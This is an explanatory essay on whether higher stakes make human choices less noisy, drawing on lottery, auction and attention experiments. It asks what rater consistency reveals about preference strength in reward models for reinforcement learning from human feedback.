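# Do higher stakes make human choices less noisy, and does a rater's consistency show that they care?

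## Choice noise, and how preference models turn it into a measure of value

Choice noise is the part of a person's choices that varies when the options and the person's preferences stay the same. For example, someone might choose lottery A over lottery B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, without learning anything new or changing their preferences. Such reversals are common even when people choose for real money. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) had 103 students in Zurich choose between lotteries in 37 pairs, showing each pair four times at scattered points in the session. At the end, they played out one randomly selected choice per student for money. All but three students contradicted themselves on at least one pair, but in 81% of cases a student picked the same lottery all four times.

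Economists have tested for decades whether larger payoffs reduce this noise, and the results differ from task to task. The question now also matters for AI because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people called raters compare two AI answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual fitting formula turns consistency into a measure of value, because the more consistently raters pick one answer over another, the further apart the two scores are. Raters rarely have to live with the answers they judge, so it is far from clear that their consistency measures how much the answers matter to them.

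### From a utility gap to a probability

The standard account of noisy choice assigns each option a utility, a number for how good it is for the person choosing. Without noise, a person picks A over B whenever the utility gap Δu = u(A) − u(B) is above zero. The random-utility model adds a disturbance ε, which takes a new value at every choice, so the person picks A when Δu + ε > 0. A small disturbance can reverse the choice when the options are close in utility, but only a large one can when A is much better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace this approach to L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927.

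The model still needs a shape for the disturbance. With a logistic bell curve, which looks much like the normal one, the probability takes the logit form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔu))

Here λ is the sensitivity parameter, the number for how strongly a utility gap steers choice. At λ = 0 the gap has no influence and the person might as well flip a coin. At very large λ the person takes the better option every time. In between, everything depends on the product λΔu: a product of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking A, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The formula also runs backwards. The logarithm of the odds recovers the product:

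ln[P / (1 − P)] = λΔu

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers widely use to learn reward scores from comparisons, has the same form as the logit formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its formal statement to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength γ, and the chance that i beats j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). If u is the logarithm of γ, dividing top and bottom by exp(uᵢ) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))), which is the logit formula with λ equal to 1. In a reward model, the competitors are AI answers and the utilities u are their scores.

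Setting λ to 1 makes an assumption about noise, as a derivation in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows. In the derivation, each rater has a private utility for each answer, and at the moment of choice each utility gets independent noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with spread τ. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the utility gap divided by τ. The sensitivity parameter λ is therefore 1/τ, and a Bradley–Terry score gap is a utility gap in units of the rater's own noise.

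There is some dispute about what the noise is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the same formula by assuming that each rater judges deterministically but with a personal bias, so the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. If A wins 75% of comparisons, a typical rater under the Gumbel account would sometimes choose A and sometimes B, while under the personal-bias account three in four raters would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. Only showing the same pair to the same rater again can distinguish the two accounts.

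Another possibility is that people vary their answers on purpose. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that 71% of participants gave different answers to the same question even when told that it was being asked several times in a row. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when offered the chance, but doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. In their Zurich experiment, each student chose an urn of four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and could therefore pick in advance exactly the mixture that four repeated choices would produce. The mixtures students chose did not match those in their repeated choices. In a later experiment, participants could pay for a coin flip to settle the choice. They did so 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

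The evidence leans toward error as the main source of everyday reversals, though the urn test compares two tasks that may feel different to the people doing them. The two camps disagree less than they appear to about when reversals happen. Agranov and Ortoleva find that variation occurs almost exclusively where no option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed data from that line of work and found that the options in "hard" questions, with inconsistency above 33%, had expected values within $7.25 of each other, while those in "easy" questions, with inconsistency below 7%, were $15 to $60 apart. This fits the logit formula, in which reversals must become more frequent as the gap in value shrinks.

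### Why comparisons reveal only λΔu

Choices depend on λ and Δu only through their product, so doubling every utility and halving λ leaves every choice probability unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish a person with large utility gaps and a lot of noise from one with small gaps and little noise. Choice modellers in transport and marketing have long dealt with this problem. It arises because utility has no units, as Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. A parameter that data cannot identify may still exist, according to the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's course slides, *Multinomial logit*. People do differ in how noisy their choices are, even though the comparisons do not isolate those differences.

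If one person's λ stays constant across questions, the ratio between that person's gaps can still be recovered. For example, log-odds of 2.2 on one pair and 1.1 on another mean that the first gap is twice the second. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if raters compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code, the fitted scores can't be compared across the two groups.

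Preference models run into problems when raters differ. Suppose rater 1 prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and rater 2 prefers A to B 60% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for rater 1 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for rater 2. If we fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater separately, with λ = 1 for both, the estimated gap in value between A and B is 5.4 times larger for rater 1.

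The same percentages fit other explanations equally well. Both raters may see the same difference in value, with rater 1's λ 5.4 times higher. Or rater 1 may see a difference twice as large and have a λ 2.7 times higher. Rater 2 may also be answering many comparisons without reading them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who answers some comparisons carefully and the rest by coin flip. A rater with the same preferences as rater 1 who answered one comparison in four carefully would pick A with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 60%, which is the same rate as rater 2.

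Researchers who give each rater a separate sensitivity parameter disagree about what to call it. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, call it competency. A value of 1 stands for an ideal rater, 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, and −1 for an adversary who reverses the true ranking. They note that the data determine only the product of competency and score, so they set the scale by convention, centering the scores and rescaling them to a standard size after each round of fitting. *MixDPO* (2026) starts from the same logistic expression but describes small values of the parameter as "weaker preferences". *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, an older marketing paper, draws a similar contrast between the view that some consumers care more about particular product attributes and the view that some consumers' choices are just more random.

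Shejole and colleagues can estimate how raters differ in competency because they assume that all raters share one true set of scores, so any difference in consistency must come from λ. Interpreting consistency as caring requires the reverse assumption, that all raters share one λ, so any difference must come from the scores. The comparisons don't establish either assumption, and Hess and Train show that more elaborate models have the same problem. For example, appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing because they like both, or because their choices are less noisy overall, which inflates every coefficient together. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.3 between the two responses cannot tell how much of it comes from each cause. In Hess and Train's view, published papers that claim to have separated noise from taste in this way are mistaken.

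Developers often pool everyone's picks into one reward model with one shared λ. If raters 1 and 2 judge the pair equally often, A wins 75% of the time and the pooled gap is 1.10. If rater 2 instead prefers B 60% of the time, A still wins 65% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score, so the steadier rater's preference prevails. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that when raters differ, the logit foundation is a social-choice assumption, meaning a rule for combining people's preferences. Giving rater 1 more weight may be defensible if she is steady because the outcome matters a great deal to her, but if she is steady because she always picks the longer answer, the extra weight is an accident of the method.

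The inference to test is that rater 1 cares more than rater 2. Here, how much a rater cares means how much the outcome matters to her, which economists also call intensity of preference. This differs from diligence, because a conscientious rater may work hard to compare two answers on a subject she doesn't care about. The inference also assumes that the raters have preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' responses range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the task helps to construct, to answers with no preference behind them.

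Asking raters directly how strongly they feel helps only to a degree. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset from Nvidia, raters mark a preference as 1, 2 or 3 in either direction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests these marks by holding back one rater's judgment. When the other raters all agree on the direction, it checks whether stronger marks from them predict that the missing rater will agree too. The marks do carry relevant information, but a strong mark may reflect either a large gap or a gap that is large relative to the noise, and the test can't distinguish the two.

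### What "stakes" can mean, and how stakes could reduce noise

Payoff experiments seem to offer a way around this impasse, because an experimenter can change what a choice is worth and measure how the noise changes. But "stakes" means four different things in these experiments, and they do not always change together. For example, a rater might compare two AI answers about the dose of a medicine.

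Stakes can mean the gap between the options. If one answer gives a dangerous dose and the other a safe one, a wrong pick is far worse than if the answers differ only in tone. Stakes can also mean the overall size of the options. A choice between salaries of $100,000 and $100,100 involves large sums but a trivial gap. A third sense is performance pay, where the rater earns a bonus whenever her pick matches a pharmacist's, instead of a flat fee. A fourth is whether the person choosing has to live with the result, as the rater would if she had to take the medicine herself. The last two senses are independent, since a rater can earn a bonus without taking the medicine, and a patient can take it without earning a bonus. In a hypothetical choice, which the person knows nobody will carry out, she doesn't have to live with the result, however large the sums.

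Higher stakes could affect noise in several ways. Suppose a person picks the better of two lotteries 60% of the time, and we then multiply all the prizes by ten.

If the noise stays the same and utility is proportional to money, the utility gap grows tenfold. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 4.05 and the person picks the better lottery 98% of the time, even though λ is unchanged and the person is no more careful than before. The effect is smaller if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of money, for example, the gap grows only 3.2 times and the person picks the better lottery 78% of the time.

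Effort works differently, by lowering the noise and so raising λ. Thinking is tiring, and a person may do more of it when more depends on the answer. If the extra effort halves the noise and the utility gap stays the same, the 60% becomes 69%. This is the idea behind experiments that pay people at rising rates for auction bids or counting.

Noise may also grow with the amounts. People may judge differences in money roughly in proportion to the sums involved, so that telling $100 from $110 is about as hard as telling $10 from $11. If the prizes and the noise both grow tenfold, the share stays at 60%, and higher stakes seem to have no effect.

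The routes can operate together, which makes them hard to tell apart. A rise from 60% to 69% could come entirely from extra effort, or it could happen with no extra effort if the gap grew tenfold and the noise fivefold. Performance pay does not isolate effort cleanly either, because a bonus for the right answer also widens the gap between being right and being wrong.

In one experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues made a second version of each of their 37 lottery pairs with every prize halved, and let people leave any choice to a free coin flip. People used the coin more often for the halved pairs. Halving keeps the ratios between prizes the same, so if only ratios mattered, people should have used the coin about equally often for both versions. The result suggests that the absolute differences between prizes matter. However, it concerns people's willingness to let a coin decide, which the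 researchers distinguish from their tendency to reverse their choices.

### How experimenters measure consistency

Consistency is the degree to which a person's choices repeat, or fit one ranking of the options. Experimenters measure it in at least four ways, and a change in stakes can affect one measure without affecting another.

Repeat agreement is the most direct measure. The experimenter asks the same question twice and counts how often the answers match. Rater 1, who picks A with probability 0.9, agrees with herself 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Rater 2 does so 52% of the time, barely above the 50% that coin flips produce. The figure depends heavily on which questions the experimenter includes, since a set full of near-ties makes anyone look inconsistent. It also depends on timing. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves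 but not expected value*, found 80.7% agreement among 155 people who saw each pair of gambles four times in one session. In a second study, with other gambles and 28 people who came in on three days, agreement was 76.0%. In both studies, agreement fell as the repetitions moved further apart.

Spread around a prediction suits tasks where the answer is a number, such as a bid or an estimate. The experimenter works out what theory or the facts imply and measures how widely the answers scatter around that figure. This measure can mix consistent error with inconsistency. A bidder who always offers $2 too much adds to the spread, and so does one whose bids vary widely but average out at the right figure. If the experimenter looks only at a group, differences between people also add to the scatter, even if each person is consistent.

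Economists traditionally test whether a person's choices fit a consistent ranking. No ranking fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but that person may still give the same three answers every time. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a cycle because it has too few free parameters. With ten answers, for example, it has nine parameters to fit 45 pairwise probabilities. In a perfect cycle of three, each option has one win and one loss, so the model gives all three the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance of either choice on every pair, even though the person always chooses the same way.

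A fitted λ summarizes how noisy a person's choices are in one number, but it depends on a theory of what the options are worth. The experimenter supplies the utility gaps, usually from the money amounts and some assumption about attitudes to risk, and λ measures how closely choices track those gaps. If the theory is wrong, λ drops even when the person chooses consistently. In Spicer and colleagues' first study, repeat agreement rose over the four rounds, while the share of choices that went to the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payout) fell by about 1.7 percentage points per round. The fit to expected utility, which allows each person a different valuation of money, barely changed. The share of choices that avoided the gamble whose worst outcome was likelier rose, so people seem to have been settling into a simple, cautious rule. Their choices became less noisy as measured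 by repeat agreement, but a λ fitted to expected value would very probably have fallen, which would indicate more noise.

The amount of noise can also depend on how an experimenter asks the question. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares choices between two lotteries with valuations, where a person names the amount that would make two options equally good. The two methods often seem to disagree, and many researchers have concluded that preferences shift with the question. But if the methods carry different amounts of noise, one person with one stable preference could favor the safer lottery in 90% of choices and only 60% of valuations. The researchers reexamined 323 earlier experiments, and even under their strictest assumptions they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of them. Noise does not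 explain everything, though. With data that linked each person's choices to their valuations, and stronger assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings.

None of these measures captures accuracy, the share of choices that are correct by an outside standard. The rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat her choices perfectly and never produce a cycle, and a λ fitted to answer length would be as high as the fitting procedure allows. All of this would be true however often she picked the safe dose.

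## Auctions and counting tasks paid at rising rates

Much of the evidence that higher pay makes choices less noisy comes from laboratory auctions. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. The experimenter draws each bidder's value for the object at random, say between $0 and $10, and tells it only to that bidder. A winner with a value of $8 who bid $6 takes home $2. Bidding $8 would leave no profit and bidding very little would rarely win, so the bidder has to balance profit against the chance of winning.

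Suppose there are four bidders, and your three rivals each bid three-quarters of their own value. Their bids are spread evenly between $0 and $7.50, so a bid of b beats all three with probability (b/7.5)³. If your value is v, your expected profit is (b/7.5)³ × (v − b), which is highest when b is three-quarters of v. So when everyone bids three-quarters of their value, nobody can raise their expected profit by changing their own bid. Economists call this the risk-neutral prediction because it assumes bidders care only about their average profit.

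People in the laboratory persistently bid more than the risk-neutral amount. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, offer risk aversion as one explanation, since a higher bid gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. If utility is profit raised to the power r, the best bid with four bidders is 3/(3 + r) of the item's value to the bidder. A risk-neutral bidder (r = 1) bids 75%, while a risk-averse bidder with r = 0.75 bids 80%. They also tested a model in which some people enjoy winning itself.

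### The objection that mistakes cost almost nothing

Cox and colleagues were answering Harrison (1989), who argued that researchers had been measuring bidders' mistakes on the wrong scale. Researchers had measured how far bids were from the predicted bid, but Harrison thought it more natural to measure how much expected payoff the bidder gave up.

The two scales can give very different impressions of the same error. In the example above, a bidder with a value of $8 expects to earn $1.02 from the best bid of $6. A bid of $6.40 earns 99 cents on average, so an error of 40 cents costs 3 cents. A bid of $7 earns 81 cents, so an error of a dollar costs 21 cents. The payoff curve is nearly flat at its top, and the cost of a mistake grows roughly with the square of its size. Harrison concluded that the evidence against the simple models was not significant enough to reject them.

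If Harrison was right, the scatter in laboratory bids may show little about how people behave when mistakes are expensive. Cox and colleagues disputed both his arithmetic and his interpretation of it. Utility has no units, so no loss of utility is small in itself. Money does have units, but whether 3 cents is too little to matter depends on how much the bidder cares about it, which Harrison had to assume.

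They also objected that Harrison reported only median losses. The median bid in an auction seldom wins, so changing it has little effect on anyone's expected earnings. In another comment on Harrison's article, Daniel Friedman pointed out that reporting medians would make mistakes look negligible even if four or more people all bid at random between zero and their value. The losses could add up. In one series of experiments, Cox and colleagues calculated that risk-neutral bidding would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment, but the bidders earned $22.48. In an experiment with larger payoffs, the figures were $119.28 and $42.30.

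None of this settles whether people would bid differently if mistakes cost more. The direct way to find out is to raise the cost.

### Payoffs up to twenty times larger

Auctions suit this test because the experimenter can raise the payoffs without changing the best bid. The winner's profit, the item's value v minus the bid b, is multiplied by m, so the winner receives m(v − b). For a bidder whose utility is profit raised to the power r, this multiplies the utility of every possible profit by mʳ, so the best bid stays the same. Average bids should then stay the same too, and any change in their scatter must have a cause other than a change in the best bid.

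Cox and colleagues had tripled the payoffs in earlier experiments and found no significant effect on bids. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, multiplied the normal payoffs by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20, so that a risk-neutral bidder could earn up to $250. The sample was fairly large for its time. Cox and colleagues put it at 154 cases of one person bidding through 25 auctions, at four levels of experience.

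The spread of bids fell significantly as the payoffs rose. Smith and Walker measured it by the root-mean-square error, which gives large deviations extra weight. The slope of the bids, meaning how much a person's bid rises with each extra dollar of value, increased slightly but not significantly. This increase was contrary to the expectation that high stakes would produce risk-neutral bidding, because a steeper slope takes bids further above the risk-neutral prediction.

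So the results support only part of Harrison's objection. People kept overbidding when it became twenty times as expensive, which suggests that they did not overbid only because it was cheap. But the scatter around their usual bids depended on what mistakes cost, as one would expect if flat payoffs leave room for carelessness.

The lowest multiplier was zero, so the experiment varied both whether people played for money and how much they played for. A fall in scatter across the whole range is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of raising pay that is already positive, for example from $10 to $200.

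### How effort could narrow the spread

Smith and Walker explain the result by the effort that deciding takes. In their approach, people balance the benefit of reducing error against the effort this takes, according to the summary in Smith's (2000) reprint of *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, a companion paper to the auction study. Error is the distance between a person's actual decision and the one they would make if deciding took no effort. The approach was also meant to account for Harrison's point about low costs of error.

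A simple version, which is only illustrative, shows how this works. Suppose a bidder spends effort z, and the variance of the bidding error is s/z. This is what would happen if each unit of effort produced one independent guess with variance s and the bidder averaged the guesses. Since the cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size, the average loss from errors is k times the variance, where k says how steeply payoffs fall away from the best bid. Each unit of effort costs c. The bidder then wants to make the total of these two costs as small as possible:

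ks/z + cz

More effort shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −ks/z² + c, equals zero, which gives z = √(ks/c). Putting this value into s/z gives the variance that the bidder chooses to live with:

variance = √(sc/k)

Multiplying all payoffs by 20 multiplies k by 20. Effort rises by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The variance falls by the same factor, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 2.1. If bids typically missed by 50 cents at normal pay, they would miss by about 24 cents at twenty times normal pay. The standard deviation falls only with the fourth root of k, so halving it takes 16 times the payoff, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times.

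When the multiplier k is zero, this version implies infinite variance, but nobody expects unpaid bidders to be infinitely erratic. Something besides money must give them a reason to bid sensibly. More generally, Cox and colleagues point out that in standard theory people maximize their earnings however flat the payoff curve is, so if the size of the loss affects what people do, they must be weighing money against something else.

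A constant added to the payoff multiplier can represent a person's own wish to do well. If that wish counts as much as normal pay, a twentyfold raise takes the total incentive from 2 to 21, and the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1.8. If it counts five times as much as normal pay, the total goes from 6 to 25 and the factor is only 1.4. A conscientious bidder would therefore react less to a raise than an indifferent one, so someone judging only by that reaction might wrongly conclude that the conscientious bidder didn't care.

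Higher stakes can narrow the spread of bids even if nobody tries harder, so a narrower spread does not prove extra effort. Suppose that people choose bids by the logit rule with a fixed λ, so a bid is less likely the more payoff it gives up. If the payoff lost on an error e is ke², the chance of that error is proportional to exp(−λke²), which is a bell curve with variance 1/(2λk). Multiplying payoffs by 20 then divides the standard deviation by √20, or about 4.5. The effort model also predicts less scatter at higher stakes, but by a different amount. A fall by a factor of 2 would look more like the effort model and a fall by a factor of 4 more like a fixed λ, but either model can produce intermediate numbers if it allows for pride or boredom.

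The effort model also predicts larger errors at low values within a single auction experiment, where the pay rate never changes. In the four-bidder example, a bidder with a value of $8 expects to earn about a dollar, while a bidder with a value of $2 expects less than half a cent even from the best possible bid, and so has almost no reason to think about what to bid. Cox and colleagues report that a minority of bidders do stop taking the auction seriously when their value is below about a fifth of the maximum, and bid near zero or sometimes at or above their value.

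John Kagel and Alvin Roth, who sided with Harrison, found a similar pattern: bids deviated proportionally less from the risk-neutral prediction when values were high than when they were low. Cox and colleagues note that this fits the effort model. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a constant error of 20 cents is also a much larger share of $2 than of $8.

### Thirty-one studies, and a market for sports cards

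*Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (Smith and Walker, 1993) surveyed 31 experimental studies, not all of them auctions, that compared different levels of reward. Higher rewards moved the typical result toward the rational model's prediction in several of the studies and reduced the variance of the data around that prediction in virtually all of them.

Cox and colleagues describe a 1960 bargaining experiment in which Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker widened the payoff difference between the predicted agreement and its nearest alternatives. Outcomes varied much less when the difference was larger, although the prediction held up under both payment schemes. As in the auctions, money changed the spread of outcomes more than their center.

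Variance around a prediction includes both consistent error and inconsistency, which Smith and Walker separate in their auction study by reporting the slope and the spread. In the survey's studies where the typical result moved toward the prediction, variance could have fallen for that reason alone. Where the typical result didn't move that way, people more likely became steadier. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth later criticized the effort model for neglecting people's skills, which more effort can't always replace.

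*Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments* (List and Reiley, 2002) uses bids from sealed-bid auctions in which List and Reiley sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards. Laboratory bidders, by contrast, are usually students bidding for objects that exist only on a screen. Some cards were worth about $3 and others about $70. Bidders on the expensive cards did more of the strategic bidding that theory predicts, in which people depart from their true valuation to do better in the auction. Bidders with more experience of sports-card auctions also bid more strategically, which List and Reiley take as a sign that the mental effort of working out a strategy matters.

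This suggests that the effect of stakes extends beyond the laboratory. But the measure is how closely people follow a theory, so someone who always bid exactly what a card was worth to them would score badly. People who bid on a $70 card may also differ from people who bid on a $3 card, perhaps because they are more serious collectors. The laboratory comparison is cleaner because the experimenter chooses the multiplier.

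### Paying for attention

Counting tasks have a right answer that an outsider can check, unlike auction bids and choices between lotteries, where the best choice depends on the person's taste for risk. Economists have also used counting tasks to test rational inattention, a more precise version of the effort idea. In this theory, people decide how much to find out before they choose by weighing the value of a better decision against the attention it takes.

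In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed participants a screen of 100 red and blue balls. In the simplest version, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and participants had to say which. There was no time limit, so anyone could get the answer right by counting, but very few people did. The others judged after looking for a while, and their errors show how much accuracy they thought was worth the effort.

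One of these experiments tested whether people adjust their attention to the stakes. They earned points, each of which raised their chance of winning a $20 prize. Option A paid 50 points whatever the number of red balls. Option B paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls, but only 30 or 40 if there were 49. With just these two options, people had little to gain from studying the screen, and they chose B only 28.3% of the time when there were 51 red balls. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This gave people a reason to look closely, and those who decided that there were 51 red balls could see that B was best. The share choosing B when there were 51 red balls rose to 55.6%.

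This result is hard to reconcile with the random-utility model, in which adding an option can take choices away from the existing options but can never increase the share of one of them. A fixed disturbance, or a fixed amount of blurred vision, can't produce it. The sample was small, with 28 people in four versions of the task, and only 39% of them showed a statistically significant effect individually. But the direction of the effect is hard to explain unless people look more carefully when doing so pays more.

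### How fast accuracy should rise with the prize

Rational inattention becomes a formula once there is a measure of how much a person has learned. The usual choice is mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that comes from looking. With two equally likely states, a person who has learned nothing has uncertainty ln 2, or 0.69. A person who is right with probability p in both states has reduced it by

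I(p) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.69 at p = 1. Suppose the right answer pays Δ more than the wrong one and each unit of information costs κ. The person chooses the accuracy that maximizes pΔ − κI(p). At the best point, the gain from slightly more accuracy equals its cost:

Δ = κ ln[p / (1 − p)]

Solving for p gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/κ))

This is the logit formula again, with 1/κ in place of λ. Dean and Neligh credit Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay with the general link between this cost of information and logit choice. The sensitivity parameter is now the inverse of the cost of attention. The formula also removes a distinction that seemed clear earlier, between effort that raises λ and payoffs that widen the gap. Here a larger prize makes the person attend more closely but leaves λ unchanged, so the extra effort appears in the data only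 as a wider gap.

The formula has one free parameter, so accuracy at one prize determines accuracy at every other prize. Dean and Neligh tested this with 52 people, who judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, 50 times at each of four reward levels. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, a wrong answer earned nothing, and each point gave a 1% chance of a $40 prize. They paid in chances rather than dollars because, under expected utility theory, the value of a chance is proportional to its size, whereas a second $20 may be worth less than the first.

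In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. The difference is statistically significant at the 0.1% level but far smaller than the formula predicts. The paper gives the choice shares at all four reward levels, so the prediction can be compared with the results. At 5 points, 67% accuracy implies log-odds of 0.71 and therefore a κ of about 7. The table shows what the same κ implies for the larger rewards, and the κ needed to fit each level separately.

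| Points for a correct answer | Actual accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the 5-point level | κ needed to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% (sets κ) | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 45 |
| 70 | 72% | over 99.9% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.9% | 86 |

Fitting κ to the higher reward also fails. It gives a κ of 86, which predicts that people would be right only 51% of the time at 5 points, barely better than chance. A nineteenfold increase in the reward raised the log-odds of a correct answer only from 0.71 to 1.10, while the formula predicts a nineteenfold rise.

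The gain in consistency is modest. A person who is right 67% of the time, with independent errors, gives the same answer 56% of the time when asked the same question twice. At 75% accuracy, this rises to 62.5%.

The small rewards may help explain why so few people counted the balls. The experimenters paid for only one of the 200 questions, chosen at random at the end of the session, so a correct answer was worth on average about 19 cents at the highest reward level and 1 cent at the lowest. Even at the highest level, going from 75% accuracy to certainty would have earned only about 5 cents more per question, in return for counting dozens of balls. Harrison's point about flat payoffs therefore applies here too, if people think about the session as a whole. But it doesn't explain why the formula failed, because dividing every reward by 200 leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

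### Why the average rises so slowly

Part of the answer is that people differ. Dean and Neligh found some whose accuracy was close to 50% at both the lowest and highest rewards, some who were nearly always right even for 5 points, and some who improved sharply as the reward grew. Averaging them together produces a flatter line than any one formula would predict, because the first two groups have little reason or little room to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also rises slowly within individuals. In Dean and Neligh's 221 comparisons of two reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula predicts in 66 and significantly faster in 8.

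Dean and Neligh found that some participants finished very quickly and almost always gave the same answer. In the experiment with rising rewards, a model of a person who gathers no information best described 29% of participants. Such participants matter for how we interpret consistency. Like the rater who always picks the longer answer, someone who says "49" every time is perfectly consistent whatever the pay, though right only half the time.

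Most participants' choices fit a broader version of rational inattention, in which people weigh rewards against some cost of attention, whatever its form. If people do this, their accuracy should never fall when the reward rises, and they should make sensible use of whatever they have noticed. Of the 52 participants, 81% showed no significant violation of either condition. The results don't fit the standard assumption that each unit of information costs the same. Dean and Neligh got a much better fit by raising the cost to a power of about 4.2, so that it rises slowly at first and then steeply. People then become fairly accurate for a very small reward and only slightly more accurate for a large one, which is the pattern in the table. The published version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) again finds that attention responds to incentives, but not in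 the way that the standard cost implies.

The standard formula also leaves out how hard the options are to tell apart. It depends only on the difference in payoff, so it predicts that people judging whether the number of red balls is above or below 50 will be as accurate with 51 balls as with 60, provided the prize is the same. In another experiment, 23 people made this judgment for a $10 prize, and each additional ball of distance from 50 raised their chance of being right by about 3 percentage points. Errors therefore depend on how visible the difference between the options is as well as on the difference in payoff, and a larger prize doesn't make 49 balls easier to distinguish from 51.

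### When people hold attention back

Some theories of perception assume that attention has a fixed capacity, which people use in full whatever the pay, so a larger reward can only redirect it. Caplin and colleagues devised a test of this, which checks whether the choices people made at one level of reward would have earned more at another. At 5 points per correct answer, participants in the red-ball task earned an average of 3.34 points. They would have earned 0.21 more if they had been as accurate as they were at 40 points. People already using their full capacity could not have improved in this way, so the participants must have been holding some attention back when the pay was low.

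Caplin and colleagues found the same thing in other tasks. The result was statistically significant when people judged which shape appeared most often on a screen, at all four levels of difficulty, and when they estimated the number of balls in a display, with prizes of $10 and of $20. When people counted correct equations, the results pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant. People were already more than 80% accurate in that task at very low pay, so they had little room to improve.

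When people judged the size of an angle, by contrast, Caplin and colleagues found no clear evidence that they held back attention at either prize size, and switching to the choices people made for higher rewards often produced no gain. They suggest that people may reach the limit of their perception even at low pay, so that more effort doesn't help. It is also possible that more effort would help but the usual rewards are too small to make it worthwhile.

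## Payment across task types: 74 experiments reviewed, and tests with very large rewards

Extra effort helps people count balls but may not help them judge an angle, so the effect of pay probably differs by task. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) looked for a pattern in 74 experiments that compared different levels of performance pay, including none.

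They call their selection nonrandom. They took the studies they already knew and added every article that varied payment in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998. Each study had to compare pay levels within one experiment and report the results in enough detail to classify. They counted studies instead of pooling the data, so an effect too small for any single experiment to detect would count as no effect. They suggest reading the review as an "informed essay or collection of conjectures".

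The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped most often in clerical work and in judgment tasks where attention improves the answer, such as remembering lists. In a few judgment tasks it made performance worse. In bargaining, market trading and choices between gambles, the average usually stayed about the same. But in many of the studies where the average didn't change, answers varied less.

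### Narrower spread, same average

In a study by Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott, committees of five people had to agree on a point in a two-dimensional space. Each member had a favorite point and earned more the closer the committee's choice was to it. Low pay was 1 to 5 cents per unit of distance, and high pay was $1 to $3. Game theory predicts that committees will settle at the core, a point that no majority would agree to leave. The average choice was 2.5 units from the core at low pay and 1 unit at high pay, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The variance of the choices fell much more clearly, from 20 to 7.

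Julie Irwin and colleagues found a similar effect when people stated how much they valued a $3 ticket. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had named a higher value bought the ticket at that price. The best strategy was to state your true value, because overstating it risked paying too much and understating it risked missing a bargain. Being wrong by a dollar cost 1 cent in one condition and 20 cents in the other. With the larger penalty, the standard deviation of the valuations fell by half, but the average didn't change.

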